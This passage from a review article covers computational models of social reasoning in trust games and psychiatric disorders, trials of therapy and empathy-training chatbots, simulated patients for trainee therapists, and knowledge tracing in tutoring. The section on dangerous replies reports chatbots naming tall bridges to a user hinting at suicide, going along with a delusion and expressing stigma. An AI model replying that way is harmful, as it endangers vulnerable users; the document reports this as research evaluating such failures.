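| 5 | 25 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 15 | **65** |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The level-0 trustee repays nothing and the level-1 trustee repays 10, although they are equally selfish.

A guilty trustee would also repay 10, even at level 0. With α = 1, keeping all 30 points is worth only 30 − 20 = 10 to her, whereas an equal split is worth 20. To tell such players apart, the model again assumes that people are rational apart from random slips, but it multiplies each value by a parameter β, which is low for erratic players. At β = ¼, the lowest setting that Hula and colleagues allow, the probability of repaying 10 is 0.73 for the selfish level-1 trustee, 0.58 for the guilty level-0 trustee and 0.06 for the selfish level-0 trustee. A repayment of 10 therefore almost rules out the selfish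 level-0 trustee but hardly separates the other two. The tenth round helps to separate them, because the selfish level-1 trustee then keeps everything. Researchers multiply the probabilities of all the moves a person made and choose the settings that give the highest product.

### How trust breaks down

The remaining parameters describe caution and anger. Risk aversion multiplies the value of points that the investor keeps, so at 1.4 a point kept is worth 1.4 points repaid. Irritability sets how far each disappointment moves a player towards an irritated state, in which she stops planning, feels no guilt and ignores what she has learned about her partner. With an irritability of 0.5, one poor repayment makes her next move an even mixture of calm and irritated play, a second makes it wholly irritated, and a better repayment than expected then moves her halfway back to calm. A player's expected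 irritability is her initial belief about whether her partner can become irritated. At its lowest setting, she is 99.9% sure that the partner cannot, and ten rounds of evidence barely change her mind.

In simulations, a trustee who allowed for irritation repaid generously after a sudden drop in investment, and cooperation recovered. A trustee who did not allow for it missed the chance to restore cooperation, and investments stayed low for the rest of the game.

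Hula and colleagues fitted the model to games that Brooks King-Casas and colleagues had published in 2008. In these games, 93 healthy investors played with 93 trustees. Of the trustees, 55 had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder and 38 were healthy people of similar age, sex, IQ and social background. People with the disorder often have intense, unstable relationships and fear being abandoned. In the second half of the game, investors sent considerably less to the patients than to the healthy trustees. The earlier model had overestimated investments in the patients by about 30%. The full model removed this error and predicted 43% of the investors' choices and 47% of the trustees'. Guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time.

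The patients had lower guilt on average (0.32 against 0.49), and more of them had the lowest setting for expected irritability. Neither difference would be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Hula and colleagues then called a trustee "perilous" if she had no guilt, did not expect irritation, or both. This described 60% of the patients and 29% of the healthy trustees, and the difference remained significant after the correction. Once they sorted the games by whether the trustee was perilous, they found no significant difference between games with patients and games with healthy trustees. This suggests that a subgroup of patients play in a way that destroys trust, but that a large minority do not.

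The finding needs repeating on new data, because Hula and colleagues devised the category after looking at these games. They also call it uncomfortable that the model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices. The parameters can be set in 28,800 combinations, so several different descriptions of a patient may fit her ten choices almost equally well. The differences they reported did not include the level of reasoning, which is the parameter closest to theory of mind.

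### Do patients lack guilt, or expect the worst?

If low guilt is a stable characteristic of some patients, it should also appear when they divide money. In *Expectation of Selfishness From Others in Borderline Personality Disorder*, Lévay, Bajzát and Unoka (2021) asked 30 patients and 30 healthy people to share sums with an imagined stranger, and then to guess how the stranger would share them. They scored the answers as an angle, with larger angles for more generous choices. The two groups were equally generous (33.8 degrees for the patients and 33.4 for the controls), but the patients expected the stranger to be more selfish (16.8 degrees against 24.8). On this evidence, the patients' problem is what they expect of other people. That expectation could also explain their behaviour in the trust game, since a trustee who expects to be treated badly may see nothing unusual in a low investment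 and so make no effort to repair the relationship. However, the stranger was imaginary, no money changed hands, and the study had no comparison group with other mental disorders.

Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, studied where such expectations come from. They had 50 patients and 53 healthy controls play a game in three phases. Participants first made 36 choices about dividing points with an anonymous partner, such as whether both should get five points or they should get ten and the partner five. They then predicted 54 choices by a new partner and learned after each whether they were right. A program had designed this partner to disagree with them about half of the time, so that everyone had something to learn. Finally, they made another 36 choices of their own.

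Barnby and colleagues compared models of how people's own preferences and their beliefs about others influence each other. In one model, participants start by assuming that their partner shares their preferences, and their own preferences later move towards the partner's. In another, neither happens. The first model described the controls best, and the second described the patients best. On average, the patients began with a neutral guess about whether the partner cared about equality, and observing the partner did not change their own choices. Yet they predicted the partner about as well as the controls did (72.7% correct against 77.2%, not a statistically significant difference). The modelling therefore revealed a difference in method that an ordinary test score would have missed.

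The patients again showed no sign of lacking a conscience. Their concern for equality was similar to the controls', and they gave up points for an equal split more often, in 5.2 of 12 choices against 2.9. The formula for this game is closely related to the one for guilt in the trust game, but the two games give different results for people with the same diagnosis. The patients may behave differently when a partner can let them down. The trust game's guilt parameter may instead reflect something else, such as a patient's expectation that the investor will soon stop cooperating anyway.

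The model of separate selves best described an estimated 54% of the patients, and another model fitted the rest better. Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' choices are also consistent with a model in which patients start from their own preferences but are very unsure that these apply to the partner. The conclusions also depend on the model. With the best model for each group, patients revised their beliefs about the partner's concern for equality less than controls did. When the researchers used a model in which everyone starts from their own preferences, patients revised those beliefs more than controls did. A clinician told that a patient "learns too little about others" would need to know which model that conclusion came from.

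### Reasoning too little or too much

The early work on autism came closer to measuring depth of reasoning itself. It used the stag hunt, in which two hunters move around a grid. Either can catch a rabbit alone for 10 points, but they must corner the stag together, which earns them 20 points each. A hunter loses points for each move that catches nothing, so chasing the stag while the partner goes after a rabbit wastes effort. The human plays with a computer whose strategy the researchers know. *Game Theory of Mind* (2008) shows how to infer from the human's moves whether that person is modelling the partner and, if so, to what depth.

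Wako Yoshida and colleagues used the game with autistic people in 2010. *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* (Kishida, Li and colleagues, 2012) recounts that the severity of autistic symptoms was related to a parameter for inferring how sophisticated the partner's strategy was. A separate parameter for planning ahead was related to intelligence but not to symptoms. Separating the two is useful because a person can fail at a social task just by failing to plan. *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents* (2017) found a compatible pattern in people who differed in autistic traits. Those with more traits cooperated less with a partner that adapted to them but more with one that picked its prey at random, so their difficulty was specific to partners whose intentions they had to work out.

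Kishida and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study of the trust game with 12 autistic trustees and 18 controls. Autistic trustees with a weaker response in the middle cingulate cortex during their own turn tended to have more severe symptoms (a correlation of −0.73). With only 12 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.27 to −0.92.

Paranoia may involve the opposite error. If a friend walks past without waving, the simplest explanation is that he did not see you. A deeper one is that he saw you and chose to ignore you, and a still deeper one is that he came down this street in order to ignore you. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a mathematical model. All its results come from simulated players, not patients or healthy volunteers.

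In each of the game's 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The simplest strategic sender starts by offering nothing, then offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A level-0 receiver soon recognises this and refuses offers until they reach about half. A level-1 sender exploits the level-0 receiver by opening with a fairly high offer, so that the receiver mistakes it for a sender choosing at random. The receiver concludes that refusing is pointless and from then on accepts very low offers. A level-2 receiver knows this trick and can defend against it.

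The level-2 receiver misjudges the simplest sender. It can only interpret offers as coming from a scheming level-1 sender or a random source, and the low opening offers do not fit the schemer, so it decides they are random and accepts most of them. The sender would have improved its offers after a few refusals, but the receiver refuses too rarely to discover this. Persecutory delusions can persist in a similar way when a person avoids the situations that might disprove them. The level-2 receiver also takes five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for the level-0 receiver, because it has to consider that the randomness may be a disguise.

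How far this explains paranoia depends on the model's assumption that every player takes their partner to reason exactly one level below them. Alon and colleagues point out that the error might disappear if the receiver could consider several levels at once. Real people can usually do this, so the question is whether paranoid people do it less. The simulated receiver also ends up passive and underpaid, which looks more like helplessness than suspicion. Alon and colleagues propose an experiment with computer partners that reason to different depths. They predict that people with high paranoia will reason too deeply about simple partners and be slow to stop, but will do as well as anyone against deceptive partners. People with a general deficit in theory of mind would be expected to play poorly against the deceptive partners too, so the experiment could distinguish the two accounts.

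### Would the same patient get the same result twice?

The first check on a fitted model is parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate players with known parameter values and see whether the fitting procedure finds those values again. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021) reports this check for a study in which 784 people aged 14 to 25 played as investors. The procedure recovered risk aversion well, and when it was wrong it mostly chose a neighbouring value. Risk aversion alone accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people invested, and all seven parameters together accounted for 69%. For investors, then, the trust game seems to be best at measuring reluctance to risk money, which is weak evidence of how well someone understands other minds.

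Recovery shows only that the procedure would work if people behaved exactly according to the model. A harder check is to test the same people twice. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and close to 0 if a person's two scores are no more alike than scores from two different people. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, gave 39 healthy adults a social task twice, two weeks apart. Across 153 rounds, participants had to judge whether an adviser was trying to help or mislead them. Researchers have used versions of this task to study schizophrenia, autism and borderline personality disorder. Most of the model's parameters had an intraclass correlation below 0.5. One had a correlation of 0.04, though it rose to 0.40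 when the researchers removed a few influential data points.

At a test-retest reliability of 0.5, a patient who has not changed will quite often score a full standard deviation higher or lower the second time. Her score would have to move by about two standard deviations before a clinician could be 95% confident that the change was more than noise. At a reliability of 0.9, which Karvelis and colleagues label excellent, a change of 0.9 standard deviations would be enough.

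Agreement can be higher in reward tasks without a social partner. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) found good reliability over two weeks for the speed at which 50 healthy people learned. But *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* (2023) reports reliabilities between roughly zero and 0.48 for the three parameters of another reward-learning model. Researchers evidently have to establish reliability separately for each task and parameter.

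Some of the instability may reflect real changes in the patient. According to the review *A Model of Trust Processes in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2023), women with the disorder trusted their partners as much as healthy women did after a neutral conversation, but less after one that touched on threats to the relationship. A parameter that fell after such a conversation would be correctly reflecting the change in trust. Researchers cannot distinguish this kind of change from measurement error in a single session, so they would need repeated sessions and a record of what happened before each.

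Reliable parameters can still fail to measure what their names suggest. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (2026) found generally good recovery and retest agreement in several reward tasks, but little relation between parameters from different tasks meant to measure the same thing. The parameters also had little relation to anxiety or depression. These tasks were not social, but the conflicting findings about guilt in borderline personality disorder give reason to expect similar problems with parameters from trust games.

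### From group differences to one patient

The best argument for the method is that it distinguishes between different causes of the same behaviour. Two patients may both keep too much of an investor's money, one because she does not care about fairness and the other because she does not realise that the investor will be angry. The second might benefit from practice in noticing how others react, which would do little for the first. Diagnostic labels do not make this distinction. Unfortunately, the finding with the strongest statistical support concerns the "perilous" category, which also puts both patients in one group.

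Some evidence links the parameters to life outside the laboratory. Reiter, Hula and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, followed 570 of the young people from the trust-game study for about 18 months. Those who reported a harder family life had higher irritability on both occasions, although the effect was small. Investment in the first round was also related to the quality of friendships over the following years, but measuring it requires no model, since it is the number of points a person sends before knowing anything about the partner.

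The 2018 result would make a poor diagnostic test. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people referred to a clinic have borderline personality disorder, and that the other 80 are perilous as often as the healthy trustees were. The game would flag 12 of the 20 and about 23 of the 80, so only about a third of those flagged would have the disorder. The true proportion may be even lower, because people referred with other disorders may also have trouble with trust.

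Longer games would help, as would playing several with each patient. Hula and colleagues also suggest a computer partner that chooses its moves to reveal as much as possible about the player, for instance by disappointing her once to see whether she retaliates. None of the studies described here measured patients before and after therapy, so they don't show whether better measurement would improve treatment. Barnby and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether treatment changes how patients relate their own preferences to other people's.

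The game also has a cheaper alternative, a 15-item questionnaire about mentalizing that Barnby and colleagues gave their participants. Higher scores mean more difficulty. The patients averaged 56 and the controls 38, a much clearer separation than the game produced. Earlier research had found that the questionnaire gives fairly stable scores and registers change over six months. But it relies on patients' ability to describe their own minds, which is part of what the disorder impairs, and it cannot show how they predict another person's behavior. The game would be useful in the clinic if its information about how patients make those predictions could forecast something the questionnaire can't, such as which patients will improve with a particular therapy.

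## Do systems that respond to a patient's state of mind help in treatment?

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can assess patients through ordinary conversation, without a laboratory game, and whether they can use those assessments in treatment. They have also built chatbots that help autistic people practise social skills, and others that play the patient so that trainee therapists can practise. Several trials have found benefits, but mostly in comparison with no treatment, and none shows that people improved because the system understood them.

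### Assessing patients through language

Much of the work on automated assessment looks for signs of depression or suicide risk in text. A language model reads someone's social media posts or conversations and estimates whether the person is depressed, or how severely. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of language models in this field and found that few had evaluated them in real healthcare settings.

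Such a system needs examples from people known to be depressed, and these are hard to obtain. In some studies, clinicians label users' posts, which is slow and expensive. Other studies rely on users' own statements that they have depression, or use a language model to label the posts. A system trained on people who announce their depression may partly learn to recognise openness about the illness, and so miss patients who hide it. When a language model supplies the labels, a high score may mean only that the two models give the same answers.

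Assessing how well someone mentalizes is harder still. In *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models* (Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a therapist and interviewed 15 volunteers about short stories across 50 conversations. After each conversation, the model profiled the volunteer on the axes that clinicians use in mentalization-based treatment, a psychotherapy first developed for borderline personality disorder. These axes include attention to thoughts versus feelings and understanding of oneself versus others.

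Five psychiatrists trained in this treatment read the conversations and profiles, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each profile matched their own view of the volunteer. About three-quarters of the ratings were 4 or 5. The average of the five psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of 0.60 to 0.84, depending on the axis. This implies a reliability of about 0.23 to 0.51 for a single psychiatrist, so one clinician's approval of a profile is a poor predictor of another's.

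The psychiatrists may also have been influenced by how well the profiles were written. They separately rated how well argued each profile was, and those ratings correlated with their first ratings at 0.83 or higher on every axis. Three of the five psychiatrists also co-wrote the study. Epifani and colleagues gave the volunteers no other test of mentalizing, so they could not check the profiles against an independent measure. In a stricter test, psychiatrists would write their own profiles before seeing the model's.

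### Chatbots as treatment

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI therapy chatbot to be tested in a clinical trial. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot, while the other 104 went on a waiting list.

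Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did in all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* reports that symptoms fell by up to 51% among people with depression. Participants also said they could trust the chatbot about as much as a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Staff monitored the conversations and could step in when someone seemed to be at risk, so the results apply to a supervised chatbot.

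Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list limits what the trial can establish. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while those with a chatbot have something new to try and some reason to expect improvement. Torous and Cipriani (2025), in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, argue that almost anything does better than a waiting list, and that such a trial therefore shows that a treatment is feasible but not that it is effective. They leave open whether chatbots are effective at therapy or whether some people simply benefit from talking to any chatbot.

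Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to one of three groups for three weeks. The first group used ChatMind, a solution-focused therapy chatbot that asks about the problem and what the user hopes for, then helps the user find a small step towards it. The second group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third used neither chatbot. The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with no treatment, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

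| Outcome | Therapy chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Well-being | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Only the effects on depressive symptoms were statistically significant. On a 27-point scale, the effect was 2.7 points for the therapy chatbot and 2.5 for ChatGPT. Both are below the change of about 3.3 points that clinicians usually regard as the smallest that matters to a patient.

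The therapy chatbot did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was too small to show that the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in depressive symptoms runs from 2.6 points in favour of the therapy chatbot to 2.2 points in favour of ChatGPT, so the trial could have missed a difference almost as large as the benefit of either chatbot. More than a third of the participants did not complete the final survey, and 39% of the therapy chatbot group finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

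Other trials also suggest that chatbots help more with depression than with anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) combines trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 participants, but their effect on anxiety was close to zero (0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 participants. The depression results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the average may not predict how well any particular chatbot works.

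### Does understanding the patient make the difference?

A patient who talks to a chatbot three times a week gets attention, a routine, a chance to describe her worries, and perhaps some useful exercises. These might help her even if the chatbot misjudged her state of mind. The Therabot trial compared the whole combination with no intervention. Kuta and colleagues came closer to isolating one part, the structure of solution-focused therapy, but both of their chatbots could respond to what the user said.

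To isolate the effect of modelling the patient's state of mind, a trial would need to compare two versions of the same chatbot, with the same exercises and amount of conversation. One version would choose exercises using its estimate of the patient's state of mind, and the other would use an estimate taken from a different patient. If both groups improved equally, the estimate would be adding nothing. The comparison would be safe enough for a low-risk decision, such as whether to suggest a breathing exercise or a walk. None of the treatment trials described here made this comparison.

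There is reason to expect that a good estimate of a patient's state of mind would help, since a patient who is wavering about her medication needs a different conversation from one who has decided to stop. But the PUMA system, which tracks changes in state of mind, has shown its advantage only in labelled transcripts and with simulated clients. A better reply also improves treatment only if its effect on the patient lasts beyond the conversation.

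### Can a chatbot earn epistemic trust?

Some psychotherapists have a theory of why feeling understood should help. Yirmiya and Fonagy note in *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025) that very different psychotherapies seem to work about equally well, which suggests that they share an active ingredient. They propose that this ingredient is epistemic trust, the willingness to accept what another person tells you as reliable and relevant to your own life.

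Some mistrust protects people from being misled, but those who have suffered abuse or neglect often have so much that even good advice makes no difference to them. According to the theory, this changes when a therapist describes the patient's experience in a way that she recognises. She takes this as a sign that the therapist is interested in her and worth listening to, and she becomes more open to learning, first from the therapist and later from friends, colleagues and family. The improvement lasts only if those people treat her reasonably well. The theory would fit the patients with borderline personality disorder who expected strangers to be selfish, though Yirmiya and Fonagy describe the direct evidence for it as preliminary.

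If patients open up because they feel understood, a chatbot might be able to give them that feeling. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite research in which people felt more heard by AI-generated replies than by replies from people without professional training. They also cite a study in which independent raters found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line staff, even when they knew which were which. A machine may also have an advantage with patients who fear being judged. Kuta and colleagues point to evidence that people disclose more, and worry less about how they come across, when they believe they are talking to a computer.

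Yirmiya and Fonagy nevertheless doubt that a chatbot can supply the kind of epistemic trust that therapy needs. A therapist's attention is a sign that she cares about the patient because her time and energy are limited, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing when it attends to someone. People also rate the same reply as less reliable and less emotionally attuned when they believe a machine wrote it. And a patient and therapist can each come to understand how the other sees a problem, but a chatbot has no experience of its own for the patient to understand. Yirmiya and Fonagy would therefore use AI to support therapists, for instance by helping them understand their clients better, and not to replace them.

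Trials could test the argument about effort, which would fail if patients improved just as much without any sign of effort. So far, the evidence concerns only the first step in the theory, whether people feel understood. To test the later steps, which matter more, researchers would need to measure whether patients who feel understood by a chatbot in the first weeks become more willing to learn from other people, and whether they are still better off months after they stop using the chatbot.

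Epistemic trust also carries a risk, even with human therapists. A patient who has stopped being suspicious of a source will more readily accept both its good and bad advice. Yirmiya and Fonagy warn that chatbots could exploit this credulity, and that some patients may start to treat a chatbot's statements about their feelings as facts. How much harm that does depends on how often the chatbot is wrong when it matters.

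### Stigma, delusions and hints of suicide

The best-known test of dangerous replies is in a 2025 paper by Jared Moore and colleagues, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, which Torous and Cipriani cite. The title is also the paper's conclusion. To measure stigma, they gave language models short descriptions of people with mental disorders and asked questions such as how willing the models would be to work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

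They also tested how models and commercial therapy chatbots replied to messages that a therapist would find alarming. In one message, a user who had just lost his job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some chatbots named some. In another, the user believed that he was dead, and some replies went along with the delusion. Larger and newer models did not reliably do better than older ones.

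To respond well to the bridge question, the chatbot has to put two pieces of information together. Losing a job is common, and so is an interest in bridges, but the combination may indicate that the user is considering suicide. A model might recognize this if someone asked it directly what the user was feeling, yet still answer the question about bridges. Saxena and colleagues used stories to measure this gap between identifying a mental state and acting on it. Even if the probability of suicide is only 5%, asking the user how he is coping is the better reply, because it would do little harm, while a list of tall bridges could lead to his death.

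Ordinary ways of scoring emotional support can also miss this kind of mistake. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) simulates users whose mood changes over a long conversation, and one of its scores is the user's average mood across all turns. A chatbot that helps a user feel better will score well, but so might one that agrees with a pleasant delusion. A therapist who gently questioned the delusion could lower the user's mood for several turns.

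These results may not hold for current models, because Moore and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Torous and Cipriani report that GPT-5 scored much better than all its predecessors on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, but they caution that high scores may come from matching familiar patterns. HealthBench also covers health in general, so a better score does not show that a model now catches the hint in the bridge question. Testing this would require giving current models the same kinds of message in new wording, since the original examples have circulated widely and may be in the training data.

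The evidence often leaves out the patients for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Torous and Cipriani describe a company that built an AI model for therapy but tells users in crisis that they are not allowed to use it. This rule may protect the company, but it protects users only if the chatbot can recognise a crisis. Press reports of delusions and dependence among users of general chatbots add to the concern, but they cannot show how common these problems are or whether the chatbots caused them.

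### Practising empathy with a chatbot

Chatbots for autistic people often have a narrower aim, which makes them easier to test. Noora, developed at Stanford University, coaches people in replying with empathy. It presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful", which the user classifies as positive, neutral or negative and then replies to. GPT-4 evaluates the reply and explains what was good or bad about it. If the user writes "Well mine isn't", Noora explains that this may sound uncaring and offers a better answer that the researchers have checked.

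Noora therefore evaluates what the user says, while the user infers a mental state. The developers kept it from holding open-ended conversations, partly because autistic adults may be very trusting of chatbots. They prepared and checked about 330 opening statements in advance so that the model could not generate unsuitable ones.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Fifteen practised with Noora for four weeks while the other 15 waited. Before and after this period, each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a specialist who mentioned things such as a headache or a good weekend. In nearly all the final conversations, the specialist did not know which group the participant was in.

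The proportion of empathetic replies in these conversations rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group. This large difference appeared in conversation with a person, a result that many earlier programs had not achieved or had not been tested for. In absolute terms, though, the gain was a few sentences. In a conversation with five openings for empathy, the study's minimum, the Noora group went from about one empathetic reply to two or three.

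The trial also had a serious problem with its randomisation. Because of a software fault, Noora showed the first ten people in the treatment group some statements that did not call for empathy. The researchers replaced these ten with new recruits matched to people already in the control group. Two-thirds of the treatment group were therefore recruited differently from the controls, so the two groups may have differed by more than chance. The treatment group also started with lower scores, which left it more room to improve.

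Noora's judgements were fairly good. Two human raters agreed with it on 85% of a sample of 300 replies. Some of its mistakes came from being too strict. For example, it rejected "Sorry to hear that. Me too" because the second sentence shifted attention to the speaker. An autistic user who has often heard that his replies are wrong could learn from this that a normal answer is a mistake.

It is also unclear how much the participants' understanding of other people improved. The researchers counted "Bummer" as a correct reply to bad news, and someone can learn to say it without thinking much about the other person's feelings. Learning the reply may still be useful, because a colleague who gets a friendly response is more likely to continue the conversation. Some researchers object to the aim itself. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand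 each other, which he calls the double empathy problem. On this view, a program that trains only autistic people leaves all the adapting to them.

Theory-of-mind training can work without AI. *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?* (Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues, 2018) studied 135 autistic children aged 8 to 13. Those who received the training improved more in their empathic responses than those on a waiting list. Noora's likely advantage is that people can use it cheaply and at any hour. A trial with a waiting list cannot show whether Noora teaches as well as a person does.

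Another system uses a game with animated characters. In one scene, Melissa finds an employee watching a film and tells him he is working particularly hard today, and the player has to explain what she means. The game also includes scenes without irony, hints or lies, so a player can't succeed by finding hidden meanings everywhere. *Large language models for autism* (Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could mark the answers. The model marked 21 players' answers for a total of 24 cents, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of four psychologists.

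This result is weak evidence that GPT-4o marks accurately, because the overall scores could match even if it wrongly failed one player and wrongly passed another. The researchers would need to compare the marks answer by answer to rule this out. Only seven of the 25 people who began the study had an autism diagnosis. The study tested the marking, not whether playing the game improves social skills.

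### Simulated patients for trainee therapists

When a chatbot plays the patient, its designers can decide what the patient believes, which avoids the problem of the missing answer key. Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, used this to teach a central skill in CBT, working out how a patient's beliefs lead to her distress. Therapists record this in a diagram with eight parts. An invented example shows how they fit together:

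| Part of the diagram | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevant history | Her parents paid attention only to her sister |
| Core belief | "I am unlovable" |
| Intermediate belief | "If I ask for anything, people will leave" |
| Coping strategy | She never asks for help |
| Situation | A friend cancels dinner |
| Automatic thought | "She is tired of me" |
| Emotion | Sadness |
| Behaviour | She stops answering messages |

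Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these diagrams, drawing on summaries of real therapy sessions. To simulate a patient, the program gives GPT-4 one diagram and one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, upset or too eager to please. The trainee interviews the patient, fills in a blank diagram, then compares it with the original.

The researchers asked 20 experts and 13 trainees to try Patient-Ψ and plain GPT-4, which was given only a general description of a patient with depression or anxiety. The experts found Patient-Ψ more realistic, rating it 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour Patient-Ψ. One expert said that talking to plain GPT-4 was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist", because it explained its own problems so readily. Language models rated plain GPT-4 as more realistic, so developers cannot rely on them to check whether a simulated patient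 is convincing.

Trainees thought that Patient-Ψ improved their skills more than textbooks, videos and role-play did (1.6 on the same scale), and that it made them more confident. But these are opinions after two sessions with each program, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the trainees had become better at completing the diagram or treating patients.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured counsellors' behaviour. They randomly assigned 94 novices to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on each reply. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses and suggested alternatives. Before and after the 20-minute practice, each novice counselled other simulated patients, and classifiers scored the replies.

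Novices who received feedback improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who practised without feedback did not improve in these skills, and their empathy declined by 0.52 standard deviations. By the end, the feedback group was 0.72 standard deviations ahead in empathy. Both groups made fewer unsuitable suggestions.

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers measured it. They trained the feedback model and the scoring classifiers on the same expert comments, so the feedback may have taught novices to write what the classifiers score highly. The study also had no group that trained without AI and did not test the novices with real clients.

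Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the loss of empathy. Their simulated patients resisted advice, so the novices learned to give less of it. But the patients reacted in much the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep showing empathy. Designers could make simulated patients open up after an empathetic remark, but they would have to know how real patients react. If the simulated patients opened up too easily, novices would learn to expect an openness that many real patients will not show.

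## How does a tutoring system model its student, and does it teach better for it?

A tutoring system can check its guesses about a student more easily than a therapy chatbot can with a patient, because it can set another question and mark the answer. Educational software has estimated what students know this way since the 1990s. With language models, it can also look for the reason behind a wrong answer or guess whether a student is confused. Few trials have tested whether students learn more as a result.

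### Estimating mastery from answers

Knowledge tracing means estimating, answer by answer, the probability that a student has mastered a skill. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the best-known method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. It assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill such as adding fractions, and it needs four numbers:

- Prior mastery is the probability that the student had mastered the skill before the first question.
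- The slip rate is the probability that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- The guess rate is the probability that a student who has not mastered it answers correctly.
- The learning rate is the probability that a student who has not mastered it does so while working on a question.

Suppose these are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15, and the student answers correctly. Bayes' rule gives:

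P(mastered | correct) = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

She may also have learned the skill from this question, so the program adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to 0.79. If she answers wrongly, the calculation is:

P(mastered | wrong) = (0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04 ÷ 0.52 = 0.08

Adding 15% of the remaining 0.92 raises the estimate to 0.22. The estimate stays above zero because people who know how to add fractions sometimes make mistakes, and because she may have learned from this one.

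A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95, which many tutoring programs treat as mastery, and the student would move on to the next skill. A right answer followed by a wrong one would leave the estimate at 0.42, while the reverse order would leave it at 0.62. If the question had only two options, the guess rate would be about 0.5, and the first correct answer would raise the estimate to just 0.61.

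The method works badly when right and wrong answers are poor evidence of understanding. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of beginners learning to program, whose first attempt nearly always fails, often because of a missing bracket or a typing error. Bayesian knowledge tracing would treat every failure as evidence that they lack the skill, so its estimate would never show mastery. With the numbers above, if every answer were wrong, the estimate would stay at about 0.17 however much the student was learning.

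### Misconceptions, confusion and goals

A mastery score doesn't include a pupil's misconceptions or goals, so two pupils with the same estimate of 0.22 can need different help. One may believe that you always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, like the pupil who wrote 35 as the answer to 42 minus 17. The other may understand subtraction but only want to finish the homework.

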